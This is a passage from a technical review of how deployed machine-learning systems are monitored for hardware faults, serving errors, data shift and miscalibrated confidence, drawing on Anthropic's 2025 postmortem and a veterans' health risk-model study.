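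Engineers can also protect the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. When they verify the model, they calculate a checksum, a short number that depends on all the weights. The onboard computer recalculates it at start-up and at intervals during operation. If a stored bit has flipped, the two checksums will almost certainly differ. An attacker who alters the weights could also replace an ordinary checksum, so protection against tampering needs one that depends on a secret key. *SILK* (2026) embeds such checks in the weights of compressed language models and also covers data the model produces as it runs.

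Even if the weights are intact, a model can give wrong outputs if the chip multiplies them incorrectly. Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, which combines two tables of numbers, A and B, into a third, C. To check C without repeating the whole calculation, the computer picks a random list of numbers, x. It multiplies B by x and then A by the result, and compares this with C multiplied by x. For example, if A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the correct C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). With x = (1, 2), both calculations give (63, 143). If a flipped bit turns the 22 into 30, the second calculation gives (79, 143), which doesn't match the first. For large matrices, this check needs far fewer multiplications than repeating the original calculation.

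*Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi, 2026) describes a check of this kind for GPUs. The check detected every fault the researchers injected, across seven types of fault and four matrix sizes. Simpler checksums that add up rows and columns can miss errors that cancel each other, and the researchers constructed examples of such errors. In a test on a medical language model, one badly placed bit flip changed the text of 85% of the answers that had been correct. Their protection eliminated all the silent errors they observed but reduced the model's throughput by 30%. It also relies on the chip's memory having its own error correction, because the check would not detect wrong weights if they were multiplied correctly.

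Checks that need less computation look for implausible values inside the network. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping one bit can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, while flipping another changes it by less than one ten-millionth. A flipped bit in an 8-bit whole number can change it far less, because the range is much smaller. Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* that a network's resilience to errors depends on the data type, the values and the types of layer.

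An activation-range check uses these large jumps. An activation is a number that one layer of the network passes to the next. Engineers record the range of activations in each layer on normal data, and during operation the system limits or zeroes any value outside it. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) puts this method into a safety argument, with a formula for each type of fault:

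probability of loss = probability of fault × [(1 − detection rate) + (1 − mitigation rate)]

If the system detects 95% of faults and mitigates 90%, the bracket is 0.05 + 0.10, so 15% of faults count as losses in the argument. The overall risk is the sum of the losses, each multiplied by its severity.

A fault can also leave every activation within its range but produce an unusual pattern. A detector from 2018 checks the network's intermediate outputs for such patterns while the network runs. In simulations with two networks, it found up to 99% of the critical bit flips, up to 97% of its alarms were correct, and it added at most 2.7% to the computation. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues reduced the monitoring to as few as two hidden layers in *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* (2023). Their monitor responds to faulty inputs as well as memory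 faults, so an engineer still has to determine which caused an alarm.

Hardware designers can build the test into the chip. In *MOZART*, the chip tests its own processing elements during operation and switches off any that fail, replacing their outputs with zeros. With one faulty element, an image classifier lost less than 3% of its accuracy, compared with 15–33% without this protection.

Many of these detection rates come from faults that researchers injected, and real faults may look different. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a GPU's circuits for more than three million simulator hours. When a fault flipped bits in a result, it usually flipped more than one. An assurance case should therefore not rely on a detection rate measured only with single-bit flips.

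### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

Some faults affect a model only when it runs as part of a large service. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. The company runs its Claude language models on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and aims for the same quality on all of them.

The earliest fault was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version with much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how the service shared work among its servers made the error more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the original, so some users got many poor answers in a row. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's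 programming tool, in this period had at least one misrouted message. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September and finished applying the fix to other companies' platforms on 18 September.

On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a configuration error on its servers with Google chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an answer in English might contain a Thai word, or a program might have an obvious syntax error. The error affected the models Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for four days, and Sonnet 4 until Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

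Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token, discards the least likely ones and picks at random from the rest. The remaining fault went back to at least December 2024, when engineers noticed that the code for Google's chips sometimes discarded the most probable token. The model calculated probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. Two parts of the program could then get different results for which token was most probable, and the top token could be lost. The engineers added a workaround.

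In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both the 25th and the 26th), they deployed code that fixed the difference in precision, and removed the workaround. But the workaround had been hiding a fault in approximate top-k, a fast method of finding the most probable tokens. The method is meant to make mistakes only about unlikely tokens, but with certain batch sizes (the number of requests processed together) and model configurations, it sometimes gave completely wrong results. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on.

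Anthropic confirmed this fault in the model Haiku 3.5 and found reports from Opus 3 users that were consistent with it. It could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too. It then switched to an exact method and moved some more operations to 32-bit precision, which slightly reduced efficiency.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Users began to report poor answers in early August. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), first described two of the faults on 9 September, five weeks after the routing error began.

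Anthropic explains that its evaluations missed what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The evaluation scores also varied by chance. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of a 500-question test correctly, but only 40% of the questions sent to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the average score falls by about 0.3 percentage points, while chance typically moves the score by about 1.8. If 16% are misrouted, the average falls by 6.4 points, which is much easier to notice, but only if the test questions go through the same routing as users' requests.

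Anthropic also releases changes to a small group of users first, a form of staged rollout, but a small group has few failures to report when a fault affects one request in 125. The routing error became serious only after the later change to how servers shared work, and the engineers did not immediately connect that change with the rise in complaints. The faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed inconsistent. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

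Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the servers that users reach. It also added tests for unexpected characters before deployment, and planned tools for investigating users' reports without weakening privacy. Continuous evaluation on live servers seems the most useful of these measures against routing errors, because a test on a separate, correctly configured server cannot detect them. It published no figures on how much worse the affected answers were, so outsiders cannot judge how sensitive the new evaluations need to be.

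### Testing a served model from outside

Customers usually cannot inspect the weights or the chips behind an online model, but they can compare its answers with those of a trusted copy. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect about ten answers from each model to each of 20 to 25 prompts, then count how often two answers have the same character in the same position. If the models are the same, answers from different sources should match about as often as answers from the same source.

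In trials with a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for changes such as compressing the model or adding a hidden watermark to its text. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit versions. The researchers then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 differed from the versions Meta had released. A difference does not necessarily mean worse answers, since on a programming benchmark its size correlated only moderately with the difference in accuracy.

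Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, developed a cheaper test for companies that resell access to other companies' models. They repeatedly ask a model to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours, because each model has its own preferences. Suppose that a trusted copy chooses A, B and C 500, 300 and 200 times in 1,000 answers, and the reseller's model chooses them 10, 15 and 25 times in 50. The test uses a standard statistic:

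χ² = sum of (observed − expected)² / expected

The expected numbers are what each source would give if both had the same preferences. Here χ² is about 29, and the probability of a difference this large arising by chance, called the p-value, is less than one in a million.

The full test uses five questions and combines their p-values:

T = average of tan(π × (0.5 − p))

combined p = 0.5 − arctan(T) / π

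A very small p-value produces a very large term, so a single question can decide the result. The method treats any p-value below 0.0001 as 0.0001. If one question gives that value and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.0005, far below the usual limit of 0.05.

Miao and colleagues tested all 240 possible substitutions among 16 models. Tests using 250 requests gave the correct result more than 99.5% of the time for each of the four models they examined in detail, and cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents each. However, a reseller serving the right model can still trigger an alarm if it adds hidden instructions or changes the settings. A dishonest reseller might recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

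The test is also much better at detecting a complete substitution than an occasional fault. At the initial rate of Anthropic's routing error, about two of the 250 requests would have gone to the wrong servers, and at the worst hour's rate, about 40 would have. Those servers ran the same model in a different configuration, which might not have changed its preferences between letters or colours.

Other tests require different kinds of access. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs only one answer per prompt from the service, but the auditor must run a trusted copy of the model and see its internal scores. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where models differ in what they get right. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes comparisons of overall behaviour from checks that use a shared random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices.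 With the seed, an auditor can replay a request on a trusted copy and expect nearly the same tokens, except where two scores almost tie. This allows a much closer check of individual answers but requires the provider's cooperation, which a reseller secretly serving a cheaper model has little reason to give.

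## Detecting that the stream of data has changed, from 2012

A model that runs as its developers verified it can still fail if its data changes. Such a change, called a shift, is a property of many inputs together. One foggy image from an aircraft's camera is not evidence of a shift, because the verification images may have included some fog. But if a third of the fleet's images are foggy this month, compared with one in fifty of the verification images, the model's test results no longer reflect the conditions it works in. Engineers can also judge each input separately as it arrives, which takes different methods.

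### Types and causes of shift

For years, researchers gave the same kind of shift different names and used the same name for different kinds. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) proposed standard definitions. In its notation, x is the input and y is the correct answer, or label. P(x) is how often each input occurs, P(y) is how often each label occurs, and P(y|x) is how likely each label is for a given input.

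- Covariate shift: P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. The runway detector meets more fog, but a runway in fog is still a runway.
- Label shift, which they call prior probability shift: P(y) changes but P(x|y) does not. More patients have flu, but flu causes the same symptoms as before.
- Concept shift: P(y|x) changes but P(x) does not. A new drug halves the death rate among patients whose test results look the same as before.

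Moreno-Torres and colleagues use the term "covariate shift" only for problems where the input determines the label, and "label shift" only for problems where the label produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms. In the second kind of problem, "concept shift" means that P(x|y) changes while P(y) stays the same.

A label shift can make a model's predictions less accurate even when the symptoms of each disease stay the same. Suppose that 90% of people with flu have both a cough and a fever, as do 10% of other patients. If 5% of patients have flu in summer, a patient with both symptoms has a 32% chance of having it. If 20% have flu in winter, the chance is 69%. A model trained in summer would underestimate the risk in winter.

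Several of these changes can happen at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought such mixtures were rare and impossible to solve at the time. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) expect them in medicine, because an epidemic makes a disease more common while mutations and vaccines change its symptoms.

The four causes that Ashmore and colleagues list (unrepresentative training data, a faulty component, an adversary and a changing world) do not match these types neatly. People's reactions to a model are especially hard to classify. Suppose a hospital model warns doctors about patients who are likely to die, and the doctors save many of them. Patients with the same test results now die less often than those in the training data did, so the model seems to raise more false alarms, partly because it is working. A model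 retrained on the new records could learn that these patients need no warning. Lenders have a related problem, since they never find out whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

### Comparing live data with reference data

A two-sample test assesses whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same source. An engineer compares a reference sample, usually of verification data, with a sample of live data. Images contain too many pixels to compare directly, so the engineer first reduces each one to a few numbers, such as the scores the model gives to the possible labels.

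The engineer then compares the two samples on each number. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the samples in the share of images scoring below any given value. For example, if 60% of reference images and 75% of live images score below 0.9, the gap at that value is 0.15. Ten scores require ten tests, and each could give a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests, so an overall rate of 5% leaves 0.5% for each. At that level, the largest gap counts as a shift if it exceeds about 0.24 with 100 images in each sample, or about 0.08 with 1,000. The test would therefore miss a largest gap of 0.15 in the smaller samples.

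In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared many versions of this procedure on two standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of objects and animals. They altered the live images in ten ways, including noise, rotation, deliberate attacks and the removal of some or all examples of one label. The alterations affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. The table shows how often three of the methods detected a shift, for different numbers of live images.

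| What the test compared | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's scores, one at a time | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| The raw pixels, one at a time | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| The accuracy of a network trained to tell live images from reference images | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The classifier's scores gave the best results overall, and a deployed classifier already produces them. Testing all the numbers jointly did no better than testing each one separately with the Bonferroni correction, which surprised the researchers. The size of the shift mattered more than the choice of method. Using the classifier's scores, the tests detected 82% of the large shifts from 100 images, but only 54% of the small ones even from 10,000 images.

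These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since the images were tiny and most of the shifts were artificial, but the procedure is still in use. It can miss some changes even with more data, because many different images can produce the same scores. If the detector starts to mistake taxiways for runways with its usual confidence, for example, its scores may hardly change.

Consecutive items in live data also resemble each other. At ten images a second, the aircraft's camera takes 1,000 images in 100 seconds, but they all show one approach in the same weather. A test that treats them as independent could report a shift whenever an aircraft lands in the rain. Taking one image from each of 1,000 landings would give much better evidence, but it might take an airline a day or more. The procedure therefore suits slow changes across a fleet better than a sudden change during one landing.

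### False alarms from repeated tests

If an engineer tests the fleet's data every hour, and each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the 8,760 tests in a year will produce about 88 false alarms on average even if nothing changes. Dividing the 1% by 8,760 would solve this problem, but each test would then need a p-value below about one in a million to raise an alarm, so the tests would miss many real shifts.

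Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this effect with 1,000 sequences of random data whose average was known. The standard lower bound they used for that average should be wrong 10% of the time, and it was when they calculated it once per sequence. When they recalculated it as the data arrived, the share of sequences in which it had been wrong at least once quickly rose above 10%.

### Sequential tests

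A sequential test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the engineer looks at the result. The engineer can think of the test as a bet. Suppose the runway detector had an error rate of 5% in verification, and a gambler with £1 bets that the rate has risen to 10%. Each wrong output doubles the gambler's money (0.10 / 0.05), and each correct output multiplies it by 0.947 (0.90 / 0.95). If the error rate is still 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1, so the bet is fair.

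In a fair game, no more than one gambler in 100 can expect to turn £1 into £100. If more did, the average winnings would exceed the stake. Ville proved the general rule in 1939. If M is the gambler's money after t outputs, and α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm, then

P(M ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) uses this inequality to monitor whether a deployed model's stated probabilities remain accurate. A threshold of £100 limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. If the detector's error rate has doubled to 10%, the gambler reaches £100 after about 220 outputs on average. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a lower threshold can give the same protection if the engineer sets the end date for monitoring in advance.

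The gambler loses money while nothing is wrong, and after 1,000 outputs at the normal error rate, the £1 has typically shrunk to less than a ten-millionth of a pound. If the error rate then doubles, the alarm takes about 1,000 further outputs instead of 220. To remedy this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of them reaches its threshold. This no longer limits the chance of ever having a false alarm, but the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/α steps. With hourly steps, an engineer who wants at least a year between false alarms on average would need a threshold of £8,760, and would wait for about 440 outputs after the error rate doubled.

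Researchers have applied the same idea to inputs since 2003, by betting on whether new inputs are more unusual than old ones. These bets are fair only if the data is exchangeable, meaning its order carries no information. Successive camera frames break this condition. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines another difficult case, a model that adapts itself during use and also produces the scores its monitor relies on.

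### Harmless shifts and harmful ones

Reliably detecting a shift can still be useless if the shift does no harm. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs taken from the other. Their procedure detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate. The procedure also found a shift between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, which researchers had assumed were random samples of the same data. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right.

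Rabanser and colleagues judged whether a shift was harmful by obtaining correct labels for the live images that looked least like the reference data and measuring the classifier's accuracy on them. They needed labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the live images. This is a sensible approach when few images can be labelled, although accuracy on the most unusual images may be lower than accuracy on all the live images.

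Podkopaev and Ramdas test for harm directly. Their method compares error rates and raises an alarm when

lower bound on the live error rate > upper bound on the reference error rate + tolerance

The tolerance is the increase in error rate that the operator will accept, such as 5 percentage points. The lower bound remains valid however often the operator recalculates it, and the method allows for any type of shift. In one experiment, the researchers blurred, scribbled on or moved handwritten digits. Only moving the digits sideways consistently increased the network's error rate by more than the tolerance of 10 percentage points, although people can easily read digits moved this way. In another experiment, the researchers added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the heaviest did consistent harm.

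The method needs correct labels for at least some live data, though they can arrive late. For the runway detector, engineers could perhaps use the aircraft's recorded path to calculate the runway's true position in each image after landing. A hospital that predicts deaths within 90 days has to wait 90 days for its labels.

Some harmful shifts are impossible to detect without labels. In a pure concept shift, the relationship between inputs and labels changes but P(x) stays the same. The model's outputs depend only on the inputs, so their distribution stays the same too. Any method that estimates a model's accuracy without labels therefore has to assume something about how the data has changed.

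### Estimating accuracy without labels

Importance weighting assumes that P(y|x) has stayed the same. Suppose that 10% of the verification images were foggy, and the detector made errors on 20% of these and 5% of the clear ones, for an overall error rate of 6.5%. If half of the live images are foggy, the engineer gives the foggy verification images more weight and estimates an error rate of 12.5%. The estimate is wrong if the new fog is thicker than the old. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that such methods usually make strong assumptions about the source of a change, and considers cases in which the population changes and the data also becomes less reliable.

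Another approach trains a second model to predict which inputs the main model will get wrong. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses such a model only to separate likely large errors from small ones, because it predicts the exact size of an error poorly. A sequential test then raises an alarm if the share of likely large errors increases. The test's limit on false alarms holds if good outputs wrongly marked as bad are no more common in use than in the reference data.

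The test used American census data and a separate model for each state, which predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Each model was then applied to the other states and to later years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. Direct use of the second model's estimates of average error detected only 1% of the harmful shifts. An operator could take an alarm from this method seriously, but the absence of an alarm would be weak evidence that no harmful shift had occurred.

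*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that monitors how much a model's answers disagree with plausible alternatives. The last layer of the network produces a range of plausible scores for each input. The monitor draws many alternative sets of answers for a batch from these ranges, and records the largest share of answers in any set that differ from the model's own. It raises an alarm if that share is higher than in 90% of reference batches. The idea is that training leaves little room for disagreement on familiar data, but much more on data where the model is likely to fail.

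On images of lymph node tissue from a new hospital, where the model was less accurate, D3M raised an alarm 89% of the time with 10 images and 99% with 50. Comparing the classifier's scores, the approach that did best in *Failing Loudly*, raised an alarm 16% and 87% of the time. D3M was much less reliable on heart disease records. With 50 patients, it detected the problem 69% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs. An older method, Detectron, often performed as well or better, but it needs the original training data and further training during operation.

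Nguyen and colleagues also tried D3M on a model that uses hospital records to predict deaths within 14 days. The model, trained on data from before 2018, stayed about as accurate on later data, and D3M raised few false alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and applied it to other age groups, its performance fell and D3M detected the change. D3M's guarantees still depend on assumptions about the type of shift.

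A few labels can replace some of these assumptions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses predictions as provisional labels for most of the data, then corrects their bias with a small set of true labels. It reports faster and more accurate monitoring than methods that use only predictions or only true labels. For a system that can affect safety, paying experts to label a small random sample every week seems a better investment than a more elaborate method without labels.

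### A risk model for American veterans

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a model called Care Assessment Needs to estimate each patient's risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. It covers more than five million people. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied a version that the agency trained on 2016 records and introduced in January 2019. They calculated scores for every December from 2016 to 2020 and checked what had happened to the patients by the following March.

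The agency treats the top 10% of scores as high risk. Between the 2016 and 2020 scores, the share of these high-risk patients who went into hospital or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The rise in the false-alarm rate corresponded to 18,288 more patients wrongly marked as high risk. Most of the fall in the share came after the 2018 scores, as this table based on their figures shows.

| Scores from December | Average predicted risk | Actual rate | Actual rate among high-risk patients | Overall accuracy |
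|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 18.4% | 89.8% |
| 2019 | 3.9% | 3.1% | 15.7% | 90.0% |
| 2020 | 3.7% | 3.0% | 14.3% | 89.9% |

Several common monitors would have missed the 2019 change. Overall accuracy stayed at about 90%, because most patients neither went into hospital nor died, and the model correctly put most of them outside the high-risk group. The number of high-risk patients could not change, because the agency always takes the top 10%. The model's predicted risks had the same average, median and spread in 2018 and 2019, to the precision that Kolla and colleagues report, so comparing its outputs would have given little warning.

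A monitor of the inputs would probably have raised an alarm in 2020, but by then about two thirds of the decline among high-risk patients had already happened. Nineteen inputs, including telephone consultations, office visits and hospital stays, shifted markedly over the whole period, and most of these shifts arose between the 2019 and 2020 scores. The shifted inputs may not have been the main cause of the decline, since retraining the model without them did not reduce it.

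Kolla and colleagues link the decline mainly to the COVID-19 pandemic. But the 90-day period after the December 2019 scores ended in March 2020, only weeks after the pandemic began to disrupt American hospitals, so other causes probably contributed to the first fall. Predicted risks were similar but there were fewer bad outcomes, which suggests a change in P(y|x), though the study did not measure this.

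Labels would have revealed the problem. A sequential test designed to detect a fall from 18.3% to 15.7% would need the outcomes of about 2,000 high-risk patients on average, and the model identifies roughly 550,000. The only real obstacle was the 90-day wait. The agency could have shortened it by also tracking outcomes after 30 days, although these differ slightly from what the model predicts.

Monitoring without labels worked better in a simulated deployment at seven hospitals in Toronto. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) compared the outputs of a model that predicts death within two weeks, over a moving 14-day window, with reference data. The monitor detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. After these changes, the model became much worse at ranking patients with respiratory disease by risk. The monitor detected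 no change when two other hospitals adopted a more sensitive version of a third test. It detected no shift for the pandemic period as a whole, but detected one in April 2020, during Ontario's first lockdown.

A model can also keep performing well when the hospital using it goes through large changes. From October 2021 to September 2022, *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* followed a model that predicts blood culture results. The patients included 328 with COVID-19, a disease absent from the training data, and the hospital kept changing its treatment rules. The model performed about as well as it had in its original tests. A monitor that reported every change in the inputs might have led the hospital to withdraw a model that was still working.

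## Measuring confidence in a single output, from 2017

Tests for distribution shift need many inputs, but an aircraft on approach must either use or reject one particular box. A confidence measure is a number attached to a single output that should indicate how likely it is to be right. Ashmore and colleagues suggest that a system could use this number to detect wrong outputs, and they list finding a suitable measure as an open challenge.

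To support safety, confidence should usually be lower for wrong outputs than for right ones. It should also match how often outputs are right, so that about 90 of every 100 outputs with 90% confidence are correct. Both properties should hold when conditions change.

A measure can meet either of the first two requirements without the other. Suppose 95% of the runway detector's boxes are correct. If it gave every box a confidence of 95%, the confidence would match its accuracy but would not help anyone find the wrong boxes. If it gave every correct box 61% and every wrong box 60%, those figures would be far from its actual accuracy, but a threshold between them would catch every wrong box.

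### Confidence from the model's own scores

A classifier, which chooses one label from a list, usually calculates a raw score for each label. The softmax function converts the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

confidence in label k = exp(z_k) / sum of exp(z_j) over all labels

Here z_k is the raw score for label k, and exp(z) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. If "runway" scores 4 and "taxiway" scores 1, the confidence in "runway" is 95%. The result looks like a probability, but the formula doesn't ensure that it matches how often the model is right.

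*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) tested whether a classifier's highest softmax probability could reveal its errors. It reported the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, which would be 50% for a useless measure. The chance was 97% for handwritten digits, 93% for photographs with ten possible labels and 87% for photographs with a hundred.

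The confidence values were misleading. Wrong answers had an average confidence of 86% on the digits, 80% with ten labels and 66% with a hundred. When the researchers gave the digit classifier images of random noise, its average confidence was 91%. Even the 97% overstates how easy it was to detect errors. Fewer than 2% of the digit answers were wrong, so low confidence on even a small fraction of the correct answers produced many false alarms. Averaged over the possible thresholds, only about 48% of the digits below the threshold were errors.

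### Calibration and temperature scaling

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write this as

P(output is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p

To measure how far a model is from perfect calibration, engineers sort its outputs into groups with similar confidence. In each group, they compare the average confidence with the share of outputs that were right. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. This invented example has 1,000 outputs.

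| Confidence range | Outputs | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 600 | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| 50–70% | 100 | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 6 percentage points. The result depends partly on where the engineer draws the boundaries between groups, and opposite errors within a group can cancel out. Suppose a detector has 90% confidence in every box. It is always right in ordinary light, which makes up 80% of the images, and right half the time when the sun is low. Overall, it is right 90% of the time, so its calibration error is zero, even though its confidence should be 50% on an approach into low sun.

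Guo and colleagues found that networks had become more accurate but worse calibrated. On photographs sorted into a hundred classes, a small network of a 1990s design had a calibration error of 4.9 percentage points, while a far more accurate 110-layer network had an error of 16.5. They link the worse calibration to larger networks and to weaker use of methods that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. Once a large network gets nearly all its training examples right, further training can still reduce the loss by raising the network's confidence. In one case, the share of wrong answers on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse.

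The paper's remedy, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by the same number, T. With T = 2, the scores of 4 and 1 become 2 and 0.5, and the confidence in "runway" falls from 95% to 82%. Engineers choose T using labelled examples that were not in the training data. The calculation takes a fraction of a second. In the 110-layer network, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error from 16.5 to 1.3 percentage points.

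Dividing the scores by T does not change which label has the highest score, so the model makes the same errors. With only two labels, it does not change how the outputs rank by confidence either, so a threshold on the new confidences separates errors from correct answers no better than a threshold on the old ones.

### Ensembles and changed conditions

An ensemble is a group of networks that engineers train separately, usually on the same data but from different random starting points. The system averages their probabilities. If five networks give "runway" probabilities of 98%, 95%, 90%, 60% and 52%, the ensemble's confidence is 79%. A majority vote would be unanimous for "runway" and would not show this uncertainty. The ensemble needs about five times as much computation as one network, and it can still be confidently wrong when all its networks have learned the same mistake.

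*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested these methods on photographs altered by 16 types of distortion, each at five strengths. The table shows the calibration error for a large set of photographs with a thousand possible labels.

| Method | Median over the distortions | Exceeded by a quarter of the distortions |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 10.2 points | 16.4 points |
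| One network with temperature scaling | 7.2 points | 12.9 points |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.2 points | 5.3 points |

Most of the benefit came from the first five networks. Widening a single network did not have the same effect, so the ensemble's greater size does not seem to explain its advantage. But ensembles had limits. One test used DNA from ten kinds of bacteria in the training data and 60 unfamiliar kinds. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right.

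Temperature scaling does worse under shift because T reflects the conditions in the data used to choose it. In the low-sun example, if half of the images have low sun instead of a fifth, boxes with 90% confidence are right only 75% of the time. The engineer could choose a new T, but would need labelled images from the new conditions.

The networks in those experiments are now old, and some newer ones behave differently. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that recent image models tend to have too little confidence on familiar data. Their calibration error was lower on a set of especially difficult photographs than on familiar ones, whereas the error of older models rose. Part of this improvement may be a coincidence. If a model has 80% confidence and is right 90% of the time, it becomes perfectly calibrated when its accuracy falls to 80%, even if its confidence stays the same.

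The broadest recent comparison, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), covers natural changes such as new hospital scanners, different tissue stains and wildlife cameras in new places. It compares 420 models trained on eight tasks. Models that started from a foundation model, a large network already trained on broad data, were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. Ensembles of models that started from a foundation model gave the best results overall.

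Adding a few unrelated images, such as photographs of textures, to the calibration data helped when calibrating a single model. For ensembles, leaving these images out and calibrating each network before averaging worked better. Recent methods designed for shifted data were not reliably better than simpler ones. Better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar data, so an engineer may have to decide which matters more for a particular system.

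Temperature scaling still fails when the input data change severely. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, the calibration error under heavy cloud was 40.0 percentage points before temperature scaling and 40.3 after. Ensembles helped only partly. Using a Gaussian process as the final layer roughly halved the overconfidence at similar accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* concludes that developers have to design models to stay calibrated when the data change, and measure whether they do, because these methods cannot reliably repair calibration afterwards.

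### Comparing an input with past cases

The intuitive certainty measure takes its confidence from similar cases with known answers. In 2018, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, in *ICM*, proposed it as a measure that people without training in machine learning could understand. It needs only the model's inputs and outputs and some correct answers, so it works with any type of classifier. Each stored case has a weight that shrinks with its distance d from the new input:

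weight = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

certainty = total weight of stored cases whose true label matches the new output / total weight of all stored cases

σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. Suppose σ is 1, the model has labelled a new image "runway", and there are three stored images. Two are runways at distance 1, with weights of 0.61 each, and the third is a taxiway at distance 2, with a weight of 0.14. The certainty is 1.21 / 1.35, or 90%. If one of the two closer images were a taxiway and the distant one a runway, the certainty would be 55%.

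Van der Waa and colleagues tested the measure on a simulated ship that uses its thrusters to stay in one place. A neural network predicted how far the ship would drift in the next 15 minutes, so the operator would know whether it was safe to leave the controls. The measure distinguished right from wrong predictions better than a second model trained to do this, and needed only about 20 stored cases. However, the network was right 96.6% of the time, so on ordinary data a measure that always gave full confidence would also score 96.6%. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the measure detects rare errors.

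The measure depends heavily on how the engineer defines distance. For a ship, the difference between two wind speeds or wave heights is easy to interpret. Comparing images pixel by pixel can give misleading results, because moving a runway slightly to the left changes thousands of pixels but barely changes the scene. *Assurance Monitoring of Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems Using Inductive Conformal Prediction* (2021) trains a network to convert inputs into shorter lists of numbers and measures the distance between those lists. This makes the calculation practical, but it relies on a learned distance, which may be wrong for unfamiliar inputs.

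### Conformal prediction

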